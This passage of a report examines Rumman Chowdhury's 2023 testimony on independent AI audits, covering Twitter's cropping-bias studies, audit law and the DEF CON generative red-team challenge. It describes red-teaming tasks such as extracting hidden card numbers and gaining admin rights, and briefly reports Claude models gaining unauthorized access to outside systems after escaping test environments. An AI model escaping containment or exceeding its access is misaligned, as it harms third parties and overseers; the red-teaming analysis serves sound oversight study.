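# Rumman Chowdhury's June 2023 Testimony to Congress on AI Auditing

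## The hearing, the Twitter team and the four recommendations

On June 22, 2023, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury told the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that outsiders should be able to examine the systems of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Her testimony centered on independent audits, in which someone outside a company examines the company or its AI system against stated criteria. Chowdhury, who had run the machine-learning ethics team at Twitter (now X), made four recommendations: access to AI models for independent researchers and auditors, money and legal protection for people who test AI systems for flaws, a new American public institution, and a new global one.

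### The hearing

At the time of the hearing, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been open to the public for less than seven months. The chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, opened by telling members that applications like it had "taken the world by storm", according to the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Earlier that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The mood in the room was more curious than alarmed. Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia read out a solemn statement on AI and national security, then said that ChatGPT had written it.

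Before the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2023) stated its purpose as discussing how the federal government could advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner for all Americans". The charter listed six guiding questions on matters such as open-source AI, the workforce and the danger of falling behind China, but none concerned outside audits. Chowdhury was therefore bringing oversight into a discussion that the committee had framed around innovation, which helps to explain why she spent part of her five minutes arguing that good governance makes innovation easier.

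Four other witnesses testified. Jason Matheny was president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organization, and Dewey Murdick directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, wanted public computing power for researchers and start-ups. Clement Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, argued for open science and open-source software. Lux had invested in Hugging Face. Chowdhury's written testimony is misdated July 22, 2023; the transcript and the charter both give June 22.

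### Chowdhury's career

*Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing* (Chowdhury, 2023) describes a career that moved back and forth between companies and their critics. At the consulting firm Accenture, Chowdhury built a "responsible AI" practice that advised large corporations and produced a software tool to detect and reduce bias in algorithms. She then founded Parity AI, a start-up that audited algorithms, and left it for Twitter, where from February 2021 she directed the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, called META but unconnected to the company Meta. By the time of the hearing, she was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and had co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI systems. She also told the committee that she was advising on how to design audits under the European Union's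 Digital Services Act.

Chowdhury knew the work from both sides, and she also had a stake in it. In her testimony she asked, among other things, for public money for independent groups that test AI, and Humane Intelligence is such a group. She wrote openly that the work relied on volunteers and on corporate or nonprofit funding. The corporate funding is also awkward. Humane Intelligence later announced ten bias bounties, contests that reward outsiders for finding unfair or harmful behavior in an algorithm, with support from Google.org. That is the philanthropic arm of Google, whose own models such testers examine. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, particularly on the claim that auditing lacks funds and trained staff, though they don't count against the proposals themselves.

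### How Twitter tested its own cropping algorithm

Chowdhury's best evidence came from Twitter's software for automatically cropping photos to fit previews in a user's feed. In January 2018 the company announced that it was replacing its earlier method, which looked for faces, with one based on saliency, a prediction of where a person will look first in a picture. A model learns to make this prediction from recordings of eye movements. Twitter's model scored every point on a grid laid over each photo, and a second program then placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. Because only that point counted, the preview could show one face in the middle and leave out another with an almost equal score.

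In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's image preview kept favoring his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounted that thousands of people ran their own informal tests with pairs of faces over a weekend. Others complained that previews of women sometimes showed the body and cut off the head.

Twitter had checked the model for bias before releasing it. In an October 1 post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company explained that it had joined pairs of faces from different groups, run the model and recorded which face it favored, 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter found no racial or gender bias, but conceded that it should have published the method at the time. With 200 trials, chance alone can move a fifty-fifty result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so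 the test could easily have missed a modest bias, and nobody outside the company could point that out.

In May 2021, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra published a larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They sorted celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database, into four groups of 213 to 1,348 photos each: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For every pairing of groups, they drew one photo at random from each, placed the two side by side, ran the model on the joined image and noted which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point.

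Their yardstick was demographic parity, meaning that the model should pick each group about equally often. They counted a result as disparate impact against group a when

P(R=1 | A=a) / P(R=1 | A=b) ≤ 1 − ε

The upper term is the probability that the focal point lands on the person from group a, the lower term is the same probability for group b, and ε is the amount of inequality allowed.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model departed from an even split by 8 percentage points in favor of women over men. It therefore favored the woman's photo in about 58 of every 100 pairings with a man's, a ratio of roughly 0.72 in the formula above. The gap in favor of white people over Black people was 4 points overall, 7 among women and 2 among men. The combined effect of gender and race was larger, with the model favoring white women over Black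 men in 63.5% of pairings.

The cause is less clear. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, but the gender gap remained. This suggests the model was reacting to contrast across the whole joined image, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the celebrity photos, but the researchers called this explanation speculative. They also acknowledged that their labels reduced race and gender to crude categories and that Wikidata's celebrities are mostly Western. They found little support for the complaint about women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos per gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those centered on things like the number on a sports jersey.

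The researchers recommended removing the model rather than fixing it, arguing that equal rates would not make an automatic crop acceptable. The meaning of cutting a dark-skinned person out of a picture depends on whether the post is about software engineers or criminals, and the model has no access to that context. Twitter had already started testing uncropped previews in March 2021, and in May it released them to everyone for photos of standard shape on phones. Four months later, a spokeswoman still described the retirement of the algorithm as a work in progress.

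This was respectable in-house work. Twitter measured its own product, published unflattering figures along with the code, and changed the product. But it took eight months and a public outcry, and Twitter measured the faults that users had already pointed out.

### The bias bounty

Kyra Yee, who had led the cropping study with two colleagues, thought its scope was too narrow and wanted the public to be able to submit concerns that the META team had not considered. Chowdhury's idea was to adapt the "bug bounties" that software companies have long paid to people who report security holes. She had wondered at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, whether they could also work for bias. Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, approved her plan, and the team had about four weeks to organize what the company called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty.

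Twitter (2021) announced the rules in July. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, could take part between July 30 and August 6. Entrants received the saliency model and the cropping code and had to assess the harm the system could do, using both numbers and argument. Scoring was the hard part because people disagree more about what is unfair than about whether a security hole exists. According to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), the team wrote a rubric that included the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the rubric but objected to the last criterion because it steers entrants away from harms to small groups such as transgender people, who may suffer the worst harms.

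About 32 entries came in, most of them in the last hours. Four judges from AI and security, including Twitter's head of security, Peiter Zatko, awarded $7,000 in prizes. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize. According to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), Kulynych used a second AI model to generate realistic faces with different features and compared their saliency scores. Scores were higher for faces that looked young, slim and stereotypically feminine, with light or warm skin. The runner-up, a team called HALT AI, found that the software sometimes cropped out people with gray hair or in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, in third place, showed that it favored Latin script over Arabic, and another entrant found that it favored emoji with lighter skin.

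Two years later, when Representative Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon asked how diversity helps to address bias, Chowdhury cited two other findings. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she recalled an entrant who had learned that adding a single dot to a photo could change where the algorithm cropped it. Someone else had noticed that the algorithm tended to crop out people in camouflage because they blended into their backgrounds. She said her team of "highly educated Ph.D.'s" would not have thought of either.

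Each of these discoveries is modest on its own. Kulynych acknowledged that a week had left too little time for rigor and that the winning entry had many limitations. The Next Web quoted him as arguing that speed is worth the loss of rigor in that format, because a hint of harm can surface years before anyone completes a proof. His other reservation, that many harmful algorithms work exactly as their owners intend, is harder to answer. A contest to find errors will not catch a system that promotes clickbait to raise engagement. The entries do establish that the in-house study, though careful, had examined only a small part of the problem, with no test for age, disability, body weight or language.

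In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested the complaint that Twitter's image previews centered on women's bodies, for which Twitter's researchers had found no support. They ran Twitter's code on 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, all taken in front of backdrops covered in logos. In 138 of them (41%), the preview centered on the body in the way users had described. Both studies attributed such crops to lettering and logos at chest or waist height, which drew the software's focus. Their results differed because the outside auditors tested the setting where complaints had arisen. The 41% figure does not estimate the rate for ordinary photos, since the auditors selected for logos and used one narrow crop shape, but the fault was common in this kind of picture and Twitter's own sample had missed it.

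Prabhu and colleagues ran the same photos through cropping tools from Google and Apple, and the problem hardly appeared. Their work shows how much an outside examiner depends on what a company releases. With Twitter's code, they could see the score at every point and explain why a crop had gone wrong. Google's tool returned the outline of the crop and two summary scores, and they could find no public description of how Google had trained it.

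Twitter drew a similar lesson, writing in September 2021, "We can't solve these challenges alone." The META team kept publishing awkward results, including a study of political content. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* cites that study as evidence that the timeline algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries examined.

Yet every step had depended on executives' consent. Tech Brew noted that US technology companies had no obligation to open their algorithms, and that the bounty went ahead because Twitter's leaders chose to allow it. They also gave up little, since the cropping code was already public, which calmed worries about trade secrets, and the company had begun to retire the algorithm three months before the contest. The episode does not show how Twitter would have treated outside findings about a system it depended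 on for revenue.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following month, the company laid off a large part of its staff at short notice, including Chowdhury and the META team. No rule required Twitter to have such a team or to keep it under a new owner.

### The four recommendations

Seven months later, Chowdhury asked Congress for arrangements that would survive a change of management. The companies' chief executives say they spend heavily on trustworthy AI, and she told the committee that "this is true", since she had been one of the people doing that work. But she argued that the mission of academics, civil society groups and governments is to protect the public, and that closed systems leave them with only anecdotes.

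Chowdhury's first recommendation was model access, meaning whatever an outside examiner is allowed to query, inspect or test, from public use of a product to its data and internal workings. She wanted the United States to match Europe, where the law opens platform data to researchers, and Britain, which had announced that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give the government access to their models. She answered the objection that access endangers privacy and trade secrets by saying that newer technical methods let outsiders study sensitive data without exposing it.

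Chowdhury next recommended funding to train and pay independent testers, and changes to the anti-hacking laws that put them at legal risk. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its flaws. In 2023, AI companies usually invited the experts who did this and decided afterwards what to publish. Ethical hackers look for flaws in the public interest and report them, often without an invitation, so they risk being sued. At the time, Chowdhury was helping to organize a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, where thousands of people from outside the companies would test leading AI models.

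The remaining proposals were for new institutions. A national "Office of Responsible Use of Technology" would lend staff and expertise to existing agencies and research the effects of AI. Chowdhury called it non-regulatory in her spoken remarks. A global body of governments, companies and civil society would have some enforcement power and handle only problems too large for any one country.

Other witnesses made some of the same recommendations as Chowdhury. Matheny also recommended red-teaming, and went further by suggesting that the government use its contracts with cloud computing providers to require tests of large models before their release. He did not say whether independent outsiders would run the tests. Murdick's proposals were closer to Chowdhury's. According to the transcript of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he called for a third-party auditing "ecosystem"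 and a red-teaming one, and said that the government needed to learn how to request model and training data for oversight. He also raised the possibility of a new agency to monitor how existing agencies handle AI and fill the gaps between them. A later federal policy on red-teaming, auditing or a central AI office could therefore have drawn on any of two or three witnesses at the hearing, or on none of them.

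Chowdhury has a stronger claim to the recommendation of legal protection for independent testers, which no other witness raised in an opening statement and which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, took up in her questions. Chowdhury was also the only witness to propose a global body. Matheny's international proposal was only to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, the resources to help write international AI standards. Murdick, when a member asked, preferred to work with allies through existing treaties and organizations.

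## Independent audits and access to models

Chowdhury's first recommendation combined independent research with auditing. Researchers with access to a company's data choose their own questions, while auditors must apply fixed criteria, so audits need more rules. Someone has to decide what triggers an audit, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies, who reads the report and what happens if the result is bad. Chowdhury (2023) concentrated on the supply of auditors and on access. Her written testimony does not propose what should follow a failed audit.

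### When a company must submit to an audit

In a discussion of ethical standards rather than audits, Chowdhury said that a universal standard was impossible in a diverse society and suggested a flexible framework instead. Representative Bonamici, out of time, asked whether that would be voluntary, and Chowdhury said yes. Darrell Issa of California, who spoke next, told her, "We don't do voluntary here in Congress," according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Chowdhury began to make an exception for "high risk cases" and then to explain that American regulation depends on context, but Issa interrupted both times and turned to copyright. She took a firmer position on access in her written testimony, where she wanted the government to mandate it.

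Earlier, when Zoe Lofgren asked about licensing AI, Chowdhury said that the number of people using a product might determine who needs a license, so that students could keep experimenting freely. Lofgren leaned towards registration, which she thought might allow third-party audits.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, uses a size threshold of this kind and requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Regulators can check such a threshold from outside the company, but an audit requirement that depends on how a company uses its software is much harder to enforce, as New York City later found.

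### Who does the auditing

Chowdhury wrote that trained, objective auditors are hard to find and that technology companies often hire the few who exist. She gave no figures. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, listed 438 people and 189 organizations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. That is a small pool for a technology used across the economy, though any such list misses people. The list also does not show how many had gone to work for technology companies.

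The shortage matters more because the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Digital Services Act allows this arrangement but limits it. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous year and must promise not to do so in the next, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. Accounting firms such as EY, KPMG and Deloitte did much of the first round of audits. They have staff and long experience with independence rules, which eases the shortage, but experience with financial accounts does not prepare them to assess how a recommendation algorithm affects teenagers.

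### What the auditor can see

Chowdhury slightly overstates her point that outsiders have only anecdotes about closed systems. Prabhu and colleagues measured failure rates for Google's and Apple's cropping tools on hundreds of photos, though they could not explain Google's results.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

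Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in a thousand test prompts. A black-box auditor cannot tell whether some untried wording would make it comply. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use the results to search for such a prompt. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to find out whether the dangerous ability is missing or only suppressed. If the ability is there, the company's records may show where it came from.

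Casper and colleagues drew on existing research into these techniques and did not run the same audit at different levels of access to compare what each missed. Their case is strong for rare and dangerous behavior, where the main worry is a failure that nobody triggered. It is weaker for a question like whether a hiring tool selects women as often as men, which an auditor can answer with enough of the tool's outputs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) took a similar view of the most advanced systems and proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited examination to continuous checks that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditor.

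Chowdhury called the companies' secrecy objection "increasingly a concern of the past" because of the newer methods she had in mind, known as privacy-enhancing technologies. One of them is differential privacy. The auditor never sees individual records and receives only answers to questions, such as how many applicants over 50 a system rejected, after software has added a random number to each answer. A procedure M meets the definition if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

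P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the ε in Twitter's bias test. A lower ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.1, so the answer reveals very little about that person. The usual method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, which at this setting keeps the error within about 30 people 95% of the time. That error is 0.3 percentage points for a group of 10,000 applicants, which hardly matters, but 30 points for a group of 100, which makes the audit useless. Costanza-Chock worried about small groups in Twitter's scoring rules. Every further question either adds noise or weakens privacy.

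Differential privacy also protects only the people in the data. It does not hide a model's code or parameters, which companies usually mean by trade secrets. Other systems run the auditor's program on the company's computers and return only approved results, but the auditor then needs a way to confirm that the company has loaded the real model and the complete data. The government prize challenges that Chowdhury praised in this context were about detecting financial crime and forecasting infections, which are very different tasks from inspecting an AI company. Casper and colleagues relied largely on more ordinary protections, such as secure rooms on company premises, controlled connections and confidentiality agreements. Secrecy looks like a manageable problem, as it is in financial auditing, but the new technologies had not solved it.

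### Which standard, and what follows

Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired part of the hearing, disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it gives software a human quality. He wanted lawmakers to name measurable properties. Matheny suggested safety, reliability and robustness, though these are harder to define for a chatbot than for a seatbelt.

Eric Sorensen of Illinois asked how to audit AI systems for unintended output and inaccurate training data, and whether Congress should copy the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. Chowdhury pointed him instead to the Digital Services Act, which she said defined five areas, including elections and mental health, and based audits of sufficiently large companies on them. She conceded that this was "not easy" and that generative AI made it harder, and again asked for investment in auditors.

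Article 34 of the act in fact names four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and a group covering gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Chowdhury's written testimony also cites Article 34 as the source of the audit requirement, but that article requires companies to assess the risks themselves. Article 37 requires the independent audit. She was right that Article 40 gives researchers access, but the access is to data from very large platforms and search engines. Copying it would not by itself have given researchers access to the models behind chatbots, as she wanted.

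European auditors have a right of access to all relevant data and premises. They issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential material. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X had earlier dismissed Chowdhury's team, and the case was an early test of the access right she had recommended to Congress.

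### New York City's hiring law

Chowdhury's other example of mandatory auditing was New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which she cited by its bill number as "Local Law 1894-A". The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, thirteen days after the hearing. It applies to employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent bias audit of the software that is no more than a year old, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

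For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal employment agencies have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination law still applies. The fines, $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, are for failing to do the audit or give notice, not for using a biased tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss the kinds of bias that entrants in Twitter's bounty reported against older and disabled people.

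*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because some may not have used such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool assists human judgment "substantially" enough to count. The paper calls this "null compliance" because the lack of a posted report or notice does not show whether an employer broke the law. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with bad results had concluded that the law did not cover them.

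Auditors also faced unclear definitions and had trouble getting data, according to interviews that Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) conducted with 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*.

Enforcement was weak even where officials could have investigated. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in two years about tools covered by the law. Relying on complaints made little sense, since applicants rarely know that software has screened them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 help line, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

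Training more auditors, the remedy Chowdhury emphasized, would have done little to solve these problems. New York's law failed mostly because employers could interpret in their own favor whether it applied to them, and because the consequences of violating it were too slight to make them careful.

### From federal bills to state laws

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, took a position close to Chowdhury's in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). After receiving more than 1,400 public comments, it issued nonbinding recommendations that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems, and that the government help develop guidelines for auditors and invest in the people and tools that audits need.

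Three bills in Congress would have put some of these proposals into law. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in June 2023, would have let researchers study platform data for projects approved by the National Science Foundation. The VET AI Act would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 would have made companies assess the effects of their automated decisions and report to the Federal Trade Commission, a much weaker requirement than an independent audit. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

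The states went further, but slowly. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of developers of the largest models. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar publication requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Illinois will not require the audits until 2028, at least four and a half years after Chowdhury testified.

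### The White House accord

A voluntary federal commitment will come sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of oversight in the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all the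 reports. The accord also asks companies to keep their models from breaking into outside systems. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to third-party systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The public learned of these cases from the companies themselves, which is a fair argument for independent checks.

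The accord contains no new regulatory requirements, though it notes that the government might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord differs greatly from the two audit laws already in effect.

| Part of the audit | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act | White House accord |
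|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of a covered hiring or promotion tool | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Voluntary signature |
| Choice and payment of auditor | Private arrangement; auditor must have no stake in the tool or employer | Company pays; rules limit conflicts of interest | Company hires; no definition of independence |
| Access | Data on past selections, or test data | All relevant data and premises | Company can define the scope |
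| Standard | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, with no pass mark | Company's duties under the act | Whether the company's controls work |
| Reader | Public, in summary | Regulators, and the public in edited form | Board committee |
| Bad result | No penalty under this law | Response within a month; fines for breaches of the act | Company should fix the problem; no legal penalty |

In December the White House added dates. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that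 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, these dates let a company hire its auditor a month before it has settled its own standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their oversight. Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warned in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor, because the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm might, for instance, assess controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, independent review of the auditors' work, and reports that state what the examination left out. Schellman sells accredited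 AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the EU already imposes several of them on the auditors of large platforms.

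## Public red-teaming and legal protection for outside testers

Chowdhury's second recommendation was meant for testers without contracts, since contracted auditors can see only what their contracts allow. She called red-teaming under company control "necessary but insufficient" and wanted Congress to fund independent testers and to protect them from lawsuits when they test without a company's invitation. Her main evidence for the funding was to come from the DEF CON exercise, which was still seven weeks away.

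### The DEF CON exercise

Humane Intelligence ran the Generative Red Team Challenge in Las Vegas from August 11 to 13, 2023, with the nonprofit SeedAI and with AI Village, a group that holds AI security events at DEF CON. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the suppliers of the eight language models as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, it took the White House's involvement to persuade the companies to take part.

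Participants had 50 minutes at a computer and a list of 21 tasks. The tasks included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a calculation wrong, invent a landmark or assert that one group of people was worth less than another. The software did not show which company's model they were talking to. Participants submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and earned points for those a judge accepted. The top three participants each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

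Judging was hard where people disagreed about what counts as harm. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's usefulness to society. Chowdhury, also a judge, thought the answer did rank people, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organizers' initial data, records 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions. The success rates below come from the organizers' later transparency report, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

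| Task | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad math | 1,668 | 76% |
| Geographic misinformation | 1,069 | 61% |
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Gaining administrator rights at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Legal misinformation | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
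| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages are easy to misread. A 76% success rate does not mean that the chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong, because participants submitted only the conversations they believed they had won. Over the whole event, judges accepted about 42% of submissions but only 15% of conversations ended in an accepted submission. (The organizers' own figure for submissions is 45.39%, which does not match their totals.)

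The participants did best with ordinary-looking questions that contained a false assumption. Someone asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot described the country as having rich reserves. One well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs, which can happen even when users mean no harm.

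The organizers published their report in April 2024, along with a dataset of the conversations. The data do not identify the vendor behind each answer, according to the summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied complete products with extra filters, so an average across all eight does not describe any product that people could use. The report's five authors included Chowdhury and employees of Google and Cohere. The organizers sent the report to the participating companies for review before publication but maintained that the analysis was independent. During the event, AI Village founder Sven Cattell had told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

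Chowdhury had objected to companies deciding what the public learns about their models' flaws. The exercise made many failures public, but people still could not tell which companies' models had failed or check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

### What a public test can show

Scale is the best argument for the format. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

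1 − (1 − p)^n

A small team that holds 500 conversations has a 5% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. The 17,469 conversations at DEF CON would raise that chance to 83%, but they were divided among eight models, so the chance is about 20% for a fault in only one of them. These figures are also correct only if all conversations are equally likely to reveal the fault, and outsiders are invited partly because some conversations are more likely to reveal it than others.

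Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. The model praised Murray's support for Native Americans but left out his part in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Only someone who knows Oklahoma's history would notice the omission, and it may not have scored because the misinformation tasks required false statements. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found that the models stated wrong information as fact more often in German than in English.

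Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were more skeptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They compared six exercises, including DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Crowds with little time tended to go for whatever was easy to break, which left the harder risks untested. The DEF CON figures fit this pattern, with 1,069 conversations for getting a model to invent a place, which the organizers rated as a beginner's task, and 414 for finding inconsistencies between languages, an expert task.

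Feffer and colleagues also distinguished "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, from "consentive" risks, where they agree, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The distinction matters for policy because a company can reasonably dispute a finding if the judges themselves couldn't agree on it, as the argument over doctors shows.

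Feffer and colleagues used their harshest phrase, "security theater", for treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. All six exercises uncovered harmful behavior, but none led a company to withhold a model. In-house teams have reasons not to recommend withholding one, and outsiders usually lack the power to insist on it. Feffer and colleagues still wanted to keep red-teaming, because in every case it had revealed problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They proposed that organizers decide in advance what they are testing for, what counts as success, who will see the report and who must fix the faults.

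Researchers at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies technology's social effects, had already argued for defining harms concretely and using other evaluations alongside red-teaming. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), the institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. Another critique, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), criticized testers for concentrating on technical flaws in the model, when military and cybersecurity red teams had learned to question a whole plan or system.

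The organizers accepted much of this. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village conceded that single examples of bad behavior "can tell you where to look" but do not measure how a model performs. It therefore asked participants in the 2024 event to report evidence of systematic flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part and that a panel from OLMo's own safety program judged their reports, paying cash for those that showed the model's documentation needed to change. Independent experts were available to mediate disputes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found this version "less flashy and more procedural". It was also closer to what Chowdhury had asked for, because the developer was publicly identified and had to respond to the findings. However, the Allen Institute was an unusually willing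 subject because it already publishes its models openly.

### Red-teaming in government

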